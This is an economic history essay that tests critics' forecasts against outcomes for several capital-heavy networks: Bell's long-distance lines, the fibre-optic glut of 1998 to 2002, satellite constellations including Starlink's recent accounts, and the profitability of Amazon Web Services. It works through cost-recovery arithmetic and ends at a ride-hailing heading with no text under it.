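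The costs are harder to divide than the revenue. A long-distance call uses the caller's telephone, the wire to the local exchange and the exchange, all of which also serve local calls. Gabel puts the average investment at about $200 per telephone around 1900. Recovering that sum over 20 years at 10 per cent takes $23.50 a year. Suppose a subscriber pays $30 a year for 1,500 local calls and $10 for ten long-distance calls. If the company divides the $23.50 by number of calls, long distance's share is 16 cents. If it divides the cost by revenue, the share is $5.87. Switching from the first method to the second moves more than half of the $10 from profit to cost.

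A company can justify unprofitable long lines if they protect its profits elsewhere, and Bell had large profits to protect. By Gabel's account, it had earned a return of almost 46 per cent on its shareholders' investment during the patent monopoly. According to *AT&T's Strategic Response to Competition*, an article in the Journal of Economic History, Bell's managers did not cut prices to keep rivals out because they expected to keep control of the industry through the long-distance network and patent lawsuits. That strategy failed at first. The independents took about half of the market, and Bell's average revenue per telephone fell from $88 in 1895 to $43 in 1907, though some of the fall came from adding customers who could afford only cheaper service.

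Bell regained its dominance after 1907, when Vail began buying the independents instead of building networks to compete with them. Mueller (1989), in *The Telephone War*, doubts that the very long lines contributed much. For years Bell and the independents refused to connect their networks, so a customer who wanted to reach everyone had to rent two telephones. Mueller mapped the places that subscribers in three cities could reach and concluded that Bell won because it offered nearly complete connections within about 100 miles. MacDougall also rejects long distance as the reason for Bell's victory, and credits its patents, its hold on the richest city markets, its publicity, and its political and financial power.

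MacDougall argues that the long lines also gave AT&T a technical reason to control the Bell System, which before 1910 was an association of fairly independent regional companies. They helped persuade the public, too, that a corporation spanning the country was legitimate. These benefits were real to AT&T's managers, but nobody can put a dollar value on them, so they could be used to excuse almost any loss. The directors were probably right that calls between New York and San Francisco would not repay the first line within a normal period, but they were wrong if they meant that the line would not benefit the network in other ways.

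### Fibre and the 100-day doubling

Optical fibre, which carries data as pulses of light through glass, was an exception to the usual pattern because the warnings about demand were sound. The industry ignored them. *Boom, bang, bust in technology investments* (2026), a section of the World Bank's World Development Report, gives capital spending by listed American telecommunications companies as $47 billion in 1995 and $121 billion in 2000.

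Much of the spending relied on a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Executives of WorldCom, a long-distance company, and its internet subsidiary UUNET repeated it for years. In the lecture slides *Technology manias*, Odlyzko (2008) calls their talks "transparent nonsense". Doubling every 100 days would multiply traffic by about 12.6 each year. Global Crossing, a rival cable builder, claimed only that traffic doubled each year. Over the three years from 1998 to 2001, when most of the building took place, WorldCom's rate implies that traffic grew almost 2,000-fold, while Global Crossing's implies that it grew eightfold. A company that built for the higher rate and got the lower one would have had about 250 times the capacity it needed.

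A calculation like Dionysius Lardner's for the railways would have exposed the problem. In May 2000 Mike O'Dell of WorldCom forecast that traffic would grow at least a million times over in the next five years. If the price of carrying data halved every year, it would fall to a thirty-second of its starting level, and revenue would have to grow 31,250 times. A business with sales of $1 billion would reach $31 trillion, about three times the output of the American economy in 2000. If prices instead fell a million times over, revenue would not grow at all, and the companies would have to pay for their new cables from existing sales.

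Odlyzko lists other warnings available at the time. WorldCom told some audiences that its heavy capital spending was over and others that it would grow tenfold each year. Sceptics had concrete evidence against the traffic claims but, as in the Railway Mania, it did not affect share prices.

Cheaper transmission made the glut worse. Equipment at each end of a fibre can send many colours of light down it at once, each carrying its own data, so a company can raise a cable's capacity without laying more fibre. Suppose traffic on a route fills one fibre in 1998 and grows eightfold in three years. With unchanged equipment, the company needs eight fibres. If new equipment lets each fibre carry 16 times as much, the traffic fills only half of one fibre, and a company that laid 100 has 99 unused.

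AT&T had gained from the same kind of improvement in the 1910s because it owned nearly all the long lines. Even when the independents had about a fifth of American telephones, AT&T had what Time called "a virtual monopoly on long distance calls", so it could pass on its savings slowly. The fibre companies all had spare cable and could buy the new equipment, so competition pushed prices down towards the cost of running the lines, which left little to repay construction.

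By 2002 only 2.7 per cent of fibre lines were in use, according to *Boom, bang, bust in technology investments*, which cites a 2002 article by Dreazen. This percentage exaggerates the money wasted, because digging the trench is the expensive part and extra fibres add little to the cost, so a sensible builder lays spares. Odlyzko's estimate that about $100 billion was spent on long-distance fibre with little to show for it is a better measure of the loss.

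Shareholders and lenders bore most of the losses. Telecommunications companies owed about $1 trillion at the time of the crash, and 23 of them went bankrupt. WorldCom's collapse in 2002 was then the largest bankruptcy in American history. Odlyzko thinks that insiders could see the lack of demand by 2001 and that creative accounting delayed the collapse by a year.

The cables stayed in the ground. Global Crossing also went bankrupt in 2002 and emerged under new owners, who had not paid to build its network. Someone who pays $5 million for a cable that cost $100 million to build needs to earn only about $590,000 a year above running costs to recover the purchase over 20 years at 10 per cent, compared with $11.7 million a year for the builder. Odlyzko made his judgement in 2008, when most of the fibre was about ten years old or less, so it is more reliable for the first investors than for the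 cables' whole working life.

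## Satellite phones and satellite broadband, 1990s to 2026

Fibre companies laid far more cable than anyone needed, but they could choose which cities to connect. Companies that put communications satellites into low orbit have less choice, because their satellites circle the whole planet, including the oceans. Several of these companies went bankrupt, and critics expected Starlink, SpaceX's broadband network, to do the same. Starlink's division made an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025, but it is still unclear whether Starlink has repaid all the money spent on it since 2015.

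### Why low orbits need so many satellites

Older communications satellites orbit 35,786 kilometres above the equator. At that height they circle the earth once a day, so they appear fixed in the sky, and each covers about two fifths of the surface. But a question and its answer spend about half a second in transit, which makes conversation awkward. From 550 kilometres the delay is less than a hundredth of a second, and a satellite that close can also pick up the weak signal of a handheld phone.

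The drawback is that a low satellite sees very little of the earth. Suppose a customer can use only satellites that are at least an angle ε above the horizon. A satellite at height h then serves this share of the earth's surface:

(1 − cos λ) / 2, where λ = arccos(R cos ε / (R + h)) − ε

R is the earth's radius, 6,371 kilometres. For a height of 550 kilometres and an angle of 25 degrees, λ is about 8.5 degrees and the share is 0.54 per cent. Covering the earth once would take more than 180 satellites even if their circles did not overlap. A working network needs many more, because the circles do overlap and each satellite passes out of a customer's reach within five minutes.

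This geometry makes nearly all the cost fixed. The company has to launch most of the network before it can offer continuous service to anyone, and after that each extra customer adds little cost beyond a terminal, the dish or handset that connects to the satellites. A lot of the network's capacity goes unused because about 70 per cent of the earth's surface is sea and much of the land is almost empty.

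The satellites also wear out quickly. SpaceX assumes its broadband satellites last three to five years. At a cost of capital of 10 per cent, $1 billion of satellites must earn $187 million a year above running costs if they last eight years, $264 million if they last five, and $402 million if they last three. A company that keeps $500 a year from each customer after running costs would need about 375,000 customers for every $1 billion spent on eight-year satellites and about 800,000 for three-year ones.

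### The constellations that failed

Iridium, backed by the electronics company Motorola, tried to meet these conditions with telephone calls. It put 66 working satellites into orbit, began service in late 1998 and was bankrupt within a year. Ordinary mobile networks had spread much faster than its planners expected, and the business travellers it was counting on could use smaller, cheaper phones that worked indoors. New owners bought the satellites for a tiny fraction of their original cost and kept the service running for customers out of reach of ground networks, such as ships and soldiers. As with Global Crossing's cables, the second owners had very little capital to recover.

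Globalstar, a rival satellite phone company, went bankrupt in 2002. Teledesic stopped work that year without building its planned broadband network, which had money from Bill Gates and the telecommunications investor Craig McCaw. OneWeb, a newer broadband company, filed for bankruptcy in March 2020 with only part of its network in orbit, and the British government and the Indian group Bharti bought it.

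The earlier failures of satellite companies were weaker evidence against Starlink in 2020 than they seemed, because the companies had failed for different reasons. Iridium and Globalstar finished their networks but found too few customers, while Teledesic and OneWeb ran short of money before they could test demand. All four also bought their launches from other companies, whereas SpaceX built its own rockets.

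### The case against Starlink

Starlink began serving customers in 2020. The doubts about it between 2019 and 2022 concerned four costs and limits.

Critics' most visible worry was the terminals, which SpaceX at first sold for less than they cost to make. Suppose a terminal costs $1,500 to make and sells for $500, and the company keeps $50 of the customer's monthly payment after running costs. The customer must stay for 20 months to cover the loss on the terminal before starting to pay for the satellites.

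Satellite capacity limited how many homes Starlink could serve in densely populated areas. If the satellites above a region can deliver 1,000 gigabits a second in total, and each home uses an average of 3 megabits a second in the evening, they can serve about 330,000 homes, whether the region contains 400,000 homes or 4 million. Satellites can therefore serve only a small share of households in a city, where cable and fibre are usually cheaper anyway. Critics concluded that Starlink's market consisted of rural homes, many of them in countries where people could not pay American prices.

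The remaining doubts were about satellites and rockets. The company would have to launch replacements for the whole network every few years, which would have been very expensive at the launch prices earlier satellite companies had paid.

### What SpaceX has reported

Outsiders could only estimate Starlink's finances until May 2026, when SpaceX filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the disclosure document American law requires before a company first sells shares to the public. PitchBook's *SpaceX Initiation Report* (2026), written before the filing, estimated that Starlink had earned $5.8 billion in 2025 before interest, tax and depreciation. SpaceX reported $7.2 billion, a figure that also excludes the cost of paying staff in shares.

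SpaceX reports Starlink's results under a segment called Connectivity, which includes households, businesses, governments and a service for ordinary mobile phones:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.87 billion | $7.60 billion | $11.39 billion |
| Operating income | $0.47 billion | $2.01 billion | $4.42 billion |
| Depreciation | $0.88 billion | $1.51 billion | $2.38 billion |
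| Capital spending | $2.46 billion | $3.50 billion | $4.18 billion |
| Left after capital spending | −$1.10 billion | $0.06 billion | $2.62 billion |
| Subscribers at year end | 2.3 million | 4.4 million | 8.9 million |
| Monthly revenue per subscriber | $99 | $91 | $81 |

The row for what was left shows operating income plus depreciation and a small write-off in 2024, minus capital spending. It excludes interest and tax. On this measure Connectivity roughly broke even in 2024 and brought in more than it spent in 2025.

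Growth continued in 2026. Operating income rose from $1.19 billion in the first quarter to $1.66 billion in the second, when Starlink had 12 million subscribers paying an average of $66 a month, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Capital spending in the second quarter was $1.4 billion, according to ICT Business.

In the three months to September, the period covered by SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026), connectivity revenue rose 69 per cent from a year earlier to $5.25 billion and operating income nearly doubled to $2.37 billion, according to Gerut's *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (2026). The segment had earned $5.2 billion in nine months, more than in all of 2025. Subscribers reached 13.6 million, served by 11,100 satellites, according to Telecompaper's *SpaceX Q3 revenues nearly triple on AI business expansion, Starlink growth*.

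The quarter's results also gave sceptics some support. Starlink added 1.6 million subscribers, down from 1.7 million in the previous quarter and below the 2.29 million analysts had forecast. But revenue rose 22 per cent over the same three months while subscribers rose 13 per cent, so part of the revenue growth came from something other than new households.

### The assumptions that failed

SpaceX made launches much cheaper by recovering and reusing the first stage of its Falcon rocket. PitchBook estimates that SpaceX has reflown first stages on 529 of 630 possible occasions and cut launch costs by up to 65 per cent. It made 63 Starlink launches in 2023, 89 in 2024 and 122 in 2025. Spreading each rocket's cost over more flights also lowered depreciation in its rocket segment by $240 million in 2025. A critic in 2019 who used the open-market price of a launch had the wrong figure, although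 it was already public that SpaceX was landing and reusing rockets.

The cost of making a terminal has fallen by 59 per cent since 2022, according to Summarised Essays' *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Starlink Has 10.3M Subscribers, $11.3B Revenue* (2026). If each doubling of output cut the cost by 20 per cent, four doublings would produce that fall. With that fall, the terminal in the invented example would now cost $615 to make, and the customer would repay the loss in a little over two months instead of 20. SpaceX includes the cost of terminals in Connectivity's expenses, so the operating profits in the table already account for any losses on them.

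Customers were also more numerous and more varied than a count of rural homes suggested. Households paid $7.2 billion in 2025, less than the roughly $8.8 billion Connectivity spent on running costs and capital. Businesses and governments paid the remaining $4.2 billion of revenue, four times as much as in 2023, and by the second quarter of 2026 they supplied more than 40 per cent of the segment's sales, as GeekWire's *Elon Musk says Starlink could deliver most of the world’s internet* reports.

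Some of this revenue comes from the capacity over the sea that critics had dismissed. Tech Labari's *What We Learnt About Starlink From The SpaceX IPO Documentation* puts average revenue per ship at about $34,000 a year, 43 times what a household pays at $66 a month. Serving a ship in mid-ocean takes no capacity from homes on land, because the satellite overhead would otherwise be idle. Samuel Insull's daytime sales of power to factories also used idle capacity.

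### The assumptions that held

Starlink's revenue per subscriber fell by a third, from $99 a month in 2023 to $66 in 2026. SpaceX attributes the decline to cheaper plans and expansion outside the United States. The Next Web's *Starlink is SpaceX’s cash machine, but the maths is getting harder* treats the decline as the main weakness in the business. Fierce Network's *SpaceX shares big plans for global broadband* reports that Bret Johnsen, SpaceX's chief financial officer, said the figure could fall further as Starlink enters poorer markets.

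Starlink's subscription revenue grew by more than half between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, even though revenue per subscriber fell by 23 per cent, because the number of subscribers rose by 105 per cent. If lower prices explained all of the subscriber growth, the price elasticity of demand would be well above one, but Starlink was also opening in new countries and adding capacity. The critics were right that it would have to expand beyond its best-paying customers to grow, but they underestimated how many other customers it would find.

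As far as the accounts show, the density limit has held too. SpaceX says it gives priority to rural and remote communities, and its 10.3 million subscribers in March 2026 were spread over 164 countries and territories. Larger satellites would raise the limit, and SpaceX planned to start launching them in the second half of 2026 on Starship, its new and much bigger rocket. Each could deliver a terabit a second.

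Replacing Starlink's satellites cost more than at least one sceptic expected. *Starlink Financials* (2025), a post on a blog about undersea cables, estimated depreciation at $520 million a year, based on 5,200 satellites costing $500,000 each and lasting five years, and called even that rate "a bit scary". The Connectivity segment's actual depreciation in 2024 was $1.51 billion. The estimate left out ground equipment and launch costs, which SpaceX adds to the recorded cost of its satellites. With launches included, the satellites on SpaceX's books in March 2026 had cost roughly $1.3 million each. The segment still made a profit because its revenue had grown much faster than the costs the sceptic had estimated.

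### How much a launch costs Starlink

When SpaceX launches Starlink satellites, it adds what the rocket segment spent on the launch, including a share of the flight hardware, to the recorded cost of the satellites. The Connectivity segment then bears that cost gradually as depreciation, instead of being charged for launches as outside customers are. Space Daily's *Most people think of SpaceX as a rocket company* (2026) counts 165 Falcon flights in 2025, 43 for customers and 122 for SpaceX itself. Live in the Future's *SpaceX Launched 170 Rockets in 2025 and Charged for 43* argues that this accounting makes Connectivity's profit margin look better than it is.

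SpaceX earned $2.58 billion from launch services in 2025, or about $60 million per customer launch. At that price, the 122 Starlink launches would have cost $7.3 billion. Connectivity's entire capital spending, on satellites, launches and ground equipment, was $4.18 billion. Paying the customer price would therefore have added at least $3.1 billion to spending and turned the $2.6 billion surplus into a deficit.

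But the price SpaceX charges customers is a poor measure of what the launches cost. SpaceX sold only 43 launches at about $60 million each, and it could hardly have found buyers for another 122. What SpaceX spent, including a fair share of the cost of developing the rockets, is a better figure for judging whether satellite broadband can pay for itself. That share is hard to settle. The rocket segment spent $3.0 billion on research and development in 2025, mostly on Starship. Starlink's next satellites depend on Starship, but the Connectivity segment pays for none of this research and development.

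Adding the rocket and Connectivity segments together removes the effect of what one charges the other. On the measure used in the table, they spent $2.0 billion more than they brought in during 2023, $1.3 billion more in 2024 and $1.1 billion more in 2025. These combined figures understate Starlink's performance, because SpaceX also wants Starship for other purposes, such as carrying AI computers into orbit. But Starlink's surplus was still smaller than SpaceX's spending on rockets.

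### How long the satellites last

The second uncertainty is how long a satellite lasts, and its effect depends on the first. The table below shows how much Connectivity would have to earn each year, before depreciation, to recover the cost of its satellites at a 10 per cent cost of capital. The first row uses $11.9 billion, the figure SpaceX recorded for them at the end of 2025. The second uses about $21 billion, which is $60 million for each of the 274 Starlink launches from 2023 to 2025, in place of SpaceX's own launch costs, plus $500,000 to build each of 9,600 satellites.

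| | Satellites last 5 years | Satellites last 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Launches at SpaceX's own cost | $3.2 billion | $4.8 billion |
| Launches at the customers' price | $5.6 billion | $8.5 billion |

Connectivity earned $6.8 billion before depreciation in 2025. It passes the test in three of the four cases, failing only when satellites are short-lived and launches are expensive. The table leaves out ground equipment and factories, which also have to earn a return, so the margin is thin for five-year satellites launched at the price customers pay.

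Evidence on how long the satellites actually last is mixed. *The Short Life Expectancy of Starlink's LEO Satellites* (2025), from the same blog, cites SpaceX's reports to the US communications regulator that it took almost 500 satellites, all less than five years old, out of orbit in the first half of 2025. SpaceX may have chosen to retire some of them early because newer models carry much more traffic, but the reason hardly matters for the accounts, since a satellite stops earning once it is out of orbit. SpaceX estimates that a one-year change in the average life would have moved its 2025 operating income by about $480 million, or roughly a ninth of what Connectivity earned.

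Replacement also takes up factory capacity. SpaceX's factory near Seattle built about 70 satellites a week in early 2026, or about 3,600 a year. Keeping a network of 11,100 satellites at the same size takes 2,200 new ones a year if each lasts five years, which leaves 1,400 for growth. If each lasts three years, it takes 3,700, slightly more than the factory could build at that pace.

### The return since 2015

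SpaceX announced Starlink in 2015, but its published segment accounts begin in 2023. They leave out the years when the company designed the satellites, launched the first thousands and sold terminals at a loss. Like Fogel's figures for the Union Pacific, they therefore cannot show whether the original investment paid for itself.

When Starlink repays its investors depends heavily on how much was spent before 2023, for which figures are missing. Suppose, purely for illustration, that SpaceX had put $10 billion into Starlink by the end of 2022. At a 10 per cent annual return, and after counting the deficit of 2023 and the surpluses of 2024 and 2025, investors would still have been owed about $12 billion at the end of 2025. If the surplus stayed at $2.6 billion a year, they would be repaid in 2032. If SpaceX had instead put in $20 billion, the balance would be about $25 billion, and the same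 surplus would barely cover the yearly return on it.

The surplus will not stay level, however. Gerut cites an analyst forecast that Connectivity's capital spending will rise from $4.2 billion in 2025 to $22.8 billion in 2028. If the assets last five years and capital costs 10 per cent a year, the 2028 spending alone would have to earn $6.0 billion a year above running costs, nearly as much as the whole segment earned before depreciation in 2025.

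## Cloud computing, 2006 to 2026

Cloud computing companies buy huge numbers of servers, the computers that run websites and company software, and rent them out over the internet. An idle server costs them almost as much as a busy one. Amazon, then an online shop with thin profits, began doing this in 2006 through a division called Amazon Web Services (AWS). Investors doubted that Amazon would earn back what it spent on the servers. In 2009 the consulting firm McKinsey raised a different doubt, that large companies would pay more to rent computers than to own them. AWS became extremely profitable, which answered the investors' doubt but didn't show whether renting cost large companies more than owning.

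### Computing by the hour

AWS opened its storage service, S3, in March 2006 and its computing service, EC2, that August, according to Darrow's *Enough about Amazon's gigantic retail business, let's talk about its cloud* (2015). GeekWire's *AWS at 20* puts the prices at 15 cents a month to store a gigabyte and 10 cents an hour to rent a computer. A customer who left one machine running all year paid $876, so Amazon had to rent out more than 1,100 machines around the clock to bring in $1 million a year. Jeff Barr, who travelled the country promoting the service, remembers reading a restaurant menu and wondering whether customers had spent enough yet to cover his steak.

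Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, told a conference that November that lack of utilisation was the company's biggest cost, ahead of power, servers and people, according to Malik's *Bezos Dilemma*. Stanford University's *Amazon Enters the Cloud Computing Business* (2008), a teaching case, reports that Amazon had to own enough servers for the Christmas rush and left up to 90 per cent of that capacity idle at other times. It presents AWS as a way to sell the idle capacity. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Amazon needed its servers back every December. A rental company must own enough servers for its customers' busiest hour, and it saves money only if its customers are not all busy at once.

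Suppose an online shop needs 100 servers for six hours each evening, and a payroll company needs 80 for six hours overnight. Each needs only 10 at other times.

| Servers | Online shop | Payroll company | Both, sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evening (6 hours) | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| Overnight (6 hours) | 10 | 80 | 90 |
| Rest of the day (12 hours) | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Needed in total | 100 | 80 | 110 |
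| Average in use | 32.5 | 27.5 | 60 |
| Utilisation | 33% | 34% | 55% |

If a server costs $50 a month to own and run, the two companies spend $9,000 a month on 180 servers of their own. A provider can serve both with 110 servers for $5,500. If it charges them $7,500 in total, the companies save $1,500 and the provider keeps $2,000. If both companies were busiest in the evening, the provider would need all 180 servers and there would be no saving to share.

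The saving grows with the number of customers. Suppose n customers each use m servers on average, their needs vary independently with a standard deviation of s (a measure of the usual swing), and the provider owns enough servers for three standard deviations above average demand. Its utilisation is

1 / (1 + 3(s/m)/√n)

If customers' demands are independent, each with a standard deviation equal to its mean, and capacity is set three standard deviations above mean total demand, utilisation is 25 per cent with one customer, 77 per cent with 100 and 97 per cent with 10,000. Real customers are less independent, since offices open at similar hours and most shops are busy in December. *McKinsey Speculates that Cloud Computing May Be More Expensive than Internal IT* (Hamilton, 2009) therefore stressed the variety of customers as well as their number. Hamilton, an engineer at AWS, was making the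 same argument Samuel Insull had made for selling electricity to homes, factories and streetcars.

### The investors' doubt

In autumn 2006, BusinessWeek ran a cover story called "Jeff Bezos' Risky Bet". SiliconANGLE's *Ten years on, Jeff Bezos' 'risky bet' on Amazon Web Services* (2016) quotes a Wall Street analyst who told the magazine that investments such as AWS were "probably more of a distraction than anything else". Data Center Knowledge's *Amazon Expands its Infrastructure Ambitions* (2006) reported that Bezos was offering more capital spending when investors wanted higher profits.

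In an interview for Cone's *Amazon at Your Service* (2007), Daniel Golding, an analyst at Tier 1 Research, said he expected charging by use to spread through the whole hosting industry. But he doubted that large companies would trust their most important software to a retailer, and he expected established firms such as IBM to enter the market. He wasn't sure Amazon should be in the business at all. Charging by use did spread through the industry, but he was wrong about which company would profit.

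By late 2007 AWS had signed up 330,000 customers, but analysts estimated its revenue at less than $50 million, or at most about $150 per customer. The Stanford case reports that some observers thought the effort was doomed and compared it with the unprofitable warehouses Amazon had built during the dot-com boom.

None of these critics compared the cost of a server with the rent it could earn. Suppose a server cost Amazon $4,000, lasted three years, took $1,500 a year to power, house and maintain, and could do the work of eight of the machines Amazon rented out at 10 cents an hour. At a 10 per cent cost of capital, Amazon had to earn about $3,100 a year from it. Renting out all eight machines continuously would bring in about $7,000 a year, so the server would pay for itself at 44 per cent utilisation. A provider with thousands of varied customers could reach that level more easily than a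 single retailer with a Christmas peak, which could not reach it alone.

### McKinsey's comparison

McKinsey's April 2009 report, *Clearing the Air on Cloud Computing*, put the cost of one processor in a typical large company's data centre at $45 a month, according to Data Center Knowledge (2009). An equivalent processor on EC2 cost between $70 and $180 for large jobs. The writer Nicholas Carr noted in *The big company and the cloud* that a fuller comparison for one unnamed client gave $150 in-house and $366 on EC2.

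McKinsey's $45 can be roughly reproduced. *Cloudonomics* (Weinman, 2012) gives two of McKinsey's inputs as $14,000 for a server with two four-core processors and 10 cents for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. Spread over four years without interest, the server costs $36 a month for each core. If it draws 400 watts and cooling takes as much again, electricity adds $7. The four years and the 400 watts are guesses, and the total leaves almost nothing for the building, so McKinsey's own calculation must have differed somewhere.

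McKinsey's most important assumption was about utilisation. It took a typical company's servers to be 10 per cent busy. *McKinsey and Cloud Computing* (Engbrecht, 2009) pointed out that McKinsey also expected the company to waste almost as much of the capacity it rented. But a company can return a rented machine when it has no work for it.

Weinman, who worked for the telephone company AT&T, had proposed a better test in *McKinsey Cloud Report's Popularity Disproves Its Own Analysis* (2009). The cost of owning depends on a company's peak need and the cost of renting on its average need, so renting is cheaper when

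rent ÷ cost of owning < peak need ÷ average need

For McKinsey's client, renting cost 2.4 times as much as owning (366 ÷ 150). At that ratio, a company whose busiest hour takes five times its average computing capacity would spend less by renting, and one whose needs never change would spend less by buying. Weinman noticed that visits to the website of the Uptime Institute, which hosted the launch of McKinsey's report, jumped fivefold when the report came out.

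Low utilisation can also mean that a company's servers are too big for their work, rather than that its demand has high peaks. McKinsey recommended virtualisation, which lets one server run several separate systems. Hamilton reports that McKinsey thought companies could reach 35 per cent utilisation this way. That would cut the cost of a fully used processor from $450 a month to $129, which is within the range EC2 charged. The advice was sound for a company with steady work and staff able to make the change.

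McKinsey also assumed that moving to the cloud would cut staff costs by only 10 to 15 per cent. Its client had 1,704 IT staff before the move and 1,448 after. Hamilton objected that the staff total included people who looked after desktop computers and telecommunications, whom the move would not affect. Lydia Leong, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, wrote in *McKinsey on cloud computing* (2009) that Gartner's data on thousands of businesses showed in-house costs far above McKinsey's figure. But she had found that cloud computing saved the largest users little money, which supports McKinsey's main point.

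McKinsey limited its claim to "current" cloud services and accepted that they suited small companies. It therefore argued only that the cloud did not pay off for large companies at the prices of the time, not that it never could.

### What AWS has earned

Amazon first published separate results for AWS in 2015. The figures for that year come from SiliconANGLE. Those for the two recent quarters come from Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026), with the 2025 revenue calculated from the growth rate.

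| | Revenue | Operating income | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, full year | $7.9 billion | $1.9 billion | 24% |
| July to September 2025 | $33.0 billion | $11.4 billion | 35% |
| July to September 2026 | $46.0 billion | $17.8 billion | 39% |

Amazon's cloud revenue roughly doubled every year from the analysts' estimate of under $50 million to the first published accounts. Amazon (2026) reported that it had reached an annual rate of $184 billion by the third quarter of 2026, 23 times the 2015 figure.

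Operating income is calculated after depreciation, so it represents the return on capital that Amazon has not yet written off. At the latest quarter's pace, AWS earns $71 billion a year, a 10 per cent pre-tax return on $710 billion. The whole company, including its warehouses and satellites, had capital spending of $128 billion in 2025 and expects $220 billion in 2026, according to D'Innocenzio's *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (2026). It spent less in earlier years. AWS therefore passes the test comfortably, and unlike Iridium and Global Crossing, it has done so under the owners who paid for its first servers.

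### What the critics held fixed

Cheaper hardware was the most predictable change, but it helps customers only if the provider lowers its prices. Amazon cut the price of its smallest machine from 10 cents an hour to 8.5 cents late in 2009. A reader of Hamilton's blog named Patrice doubted that such cuts would keep pace with falling hardware costs, because the cloud had few competitors and customers might find it hard to leave. Hamilton replied that competition would force providers to pass on their savings. The rise in AWS's margin from 24 to 39 per cent suggests that Patrice had a point, although some of the rise may come from selling more profitable services.

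Utilisation improved more for the provider than for some customers. Pooling raises the share of Amazon's servers that are rented, but a customer can still leave a rented machine idle, and Amazon charges for it anyway. *Firm Productivity and Learning in the Digital Economy* (Brand, Demirer and colleagues, 2024) studied how heavily nearly 100,000 firms used more than a billion rented machines, and found large, lasting differences both between firms and within them. McKinsey was right that moving to the cloud would not by itself stop a company from wasting capacity.

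The biggest omission was everything AWS would sell besides computing power. Google's *What we talk about when we talk about cloud computing* (2009), a reply to McKinsey, argued that the gains were much larger when customers also used a provider's applications. Engbrecht agreed that hardware was the minor expense, since software was often expensive and system administrators always were. By October 2015, AWS's database and analytics services alone brought in more than $1 billion a year. A customer who rents a database compares its price with the cost of a software licence and an administrator's salary, and a comparison of processors includes neither.

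Convenience also mattered. In *Cloud or not* (2009), the software developer Tim Bray recalled that companies had raised almost identical objections to personal computers, which cost far more than the terminals they replaced. In the 1980s, the head of computing at his employer's parent company told executives that meeting the demand was unrealistic, but staff got the machines anyway.

### Customers who left

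The argument about customers' costs returned in 2021, this time about software companies that had grown up in the cloud. Wang and Casado (2021), in *The Cost of Cloud, a Trillion Dollar Paradox*, estimated what it cost their shareholders. Both were investors at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Their calculation had four steps:

- 50 large listed software companies spent about $8 billion a year on the cloud;
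- running the same work on their own servers would halve the bill and save $4 billion;
- the stock market valued these companies at 24 to 25 times their gross profit, which is revenue less the direct cost of providing the service;
- the cloud was therefore reducing their combined market value by about $100 billion.

The last figure depends on share prices in May 2021, and at ten times gross profit it would be $40 billion. The estimate that the bill could be halved matters more, and it came from conversations with practitioners. AWS's operating margin was then about 30 per cent, so AWS spent about $70 for every $100 it charged. To cut a $100 bill to $50, a customer would have to run its servers for less than AWS spent. That is possible, because the $70 also paid for research, marketing and spare capacity that a large, steady user may not need, but a company whose demand varies could not rely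 on saving that much.

The file-storage company Dropbox moved most of its work to its own equipment and reported savings of nearly $75 million over two years. Its gross margin rose from 33 to 67 per cent between 2015 and 2017, though Dropbox attributed part of the increase to growing revenue.

The software company 37signals has published the most detail about leaving the cloud. It spent $3.2 million on AWS in 2022, and it first expected to save $7 million over five years by buying $600,000 of servers, according to ITPro's *This software company says ditching the cloud was worth $10 million*. *Back from the cloud?* reports that the forecast later rose to $10 million and the equipment bill to about $800,000, with an expected life of seven years. At a 10 per cent cost of capital, the servers must save about $160,000 a year to cover their cost if they last seven years, or $320,000 if they last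 three. Both figures are well below the savings of about $2 million a year.

37signals then set out to move its stored files off S3, where they cost almost $1.5 million a year, according to *It's five grand a day to miss our S3 exit* (2025) by Hansson, its technology chief. Heise's *Away from AWS* puts the expected saving at $1.3 million a year. Hansson acknowledges in another post that such comparisons are never exact, because 37signals already rented space in data centres and some companies would have to start renting it.

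These figures come from the companies themselves, and a company that regretted leaving the cloud would have less reason to publish its own. Of the companies Wang and Casado spoke to, even those most determined to leave kept 10 to 30 per cent of their work in the cloud. The two investors did not recommend that everyone leave, and they called the cloud the obvious choice for a new company.

CIO Africa's *The Wrong Way To Think About IT* replied that buyers care more about releasing products quickly than about cutting costs. It quoted Corey Quinn, a cloud-billing analyst, who thought companies that put savings ahead of growth were usually in decline. Quinn may be right about priorities, but his point does not contradict the estimate that large users overpay.

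### Why AWS's profit cannot settle both doubts

A high margin at Amazon is evidence against the investors' argument, but it strengthens McKinsey's for some users, because part of Amazon's profit is a cost to its customers. In the invented example, the provider charges $7,500 a month for an average of 60 servers in use, or $125 for each. The shop and the payroll company both save at that price, because each would otherwise leave two thirds of its own servers idle. A third company that needs 60 servers at every hour could own them for $3,000 a month but would pay $7,500 to rent them, which is 2.5 times as much. The ratio for McKinsey's client was 2.4.

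Amazon's lower costs weaken this result. Hamilton reported that an average company's data centre used a watt for cooling and power distribution for every watt that reached a server, while Amazon's used less than half a watt. Large customers can also negotiate discounts of 30 to 50 per cent on computing by committing to a level of use. At half price the third company would pay $3,750, and the remaining $750 a month might be less than the cost of hiring people to run its own servers.

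### AI in the recent accounts

Amazon reported that AWS's sales grew by 24 per cent in the last quarter of 2025 and by 39 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. It attributes most of the recent rise in its capital spending to AI. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October that it was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, which is more than two million a year. Although AWS was reporting record profits, Amazon as a whole spent $42.4 billion more cash than it brought in over the twelve months to September.

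The 39 per cent margin therefore combines the original rental business with a newer one that may have to recover the cost of its chips quickly. AWS's margins before the boom in generative AI, 24 per cent in 2015 and about 30 per cent in 2021, are better evidence against the sceptics of 2006.

Pooling may also matter less for the new customers. Amazon's recent agreements include ones with Meta and OpenAI, which can keep large numbers of chips busy day and night. That leaves little idle time for a provider to sell to someone else, so, like 37signals, these companies have more to gain from owning their machines if they can raise the money to buy them.

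## Ride-hailing, 2014 to 2026

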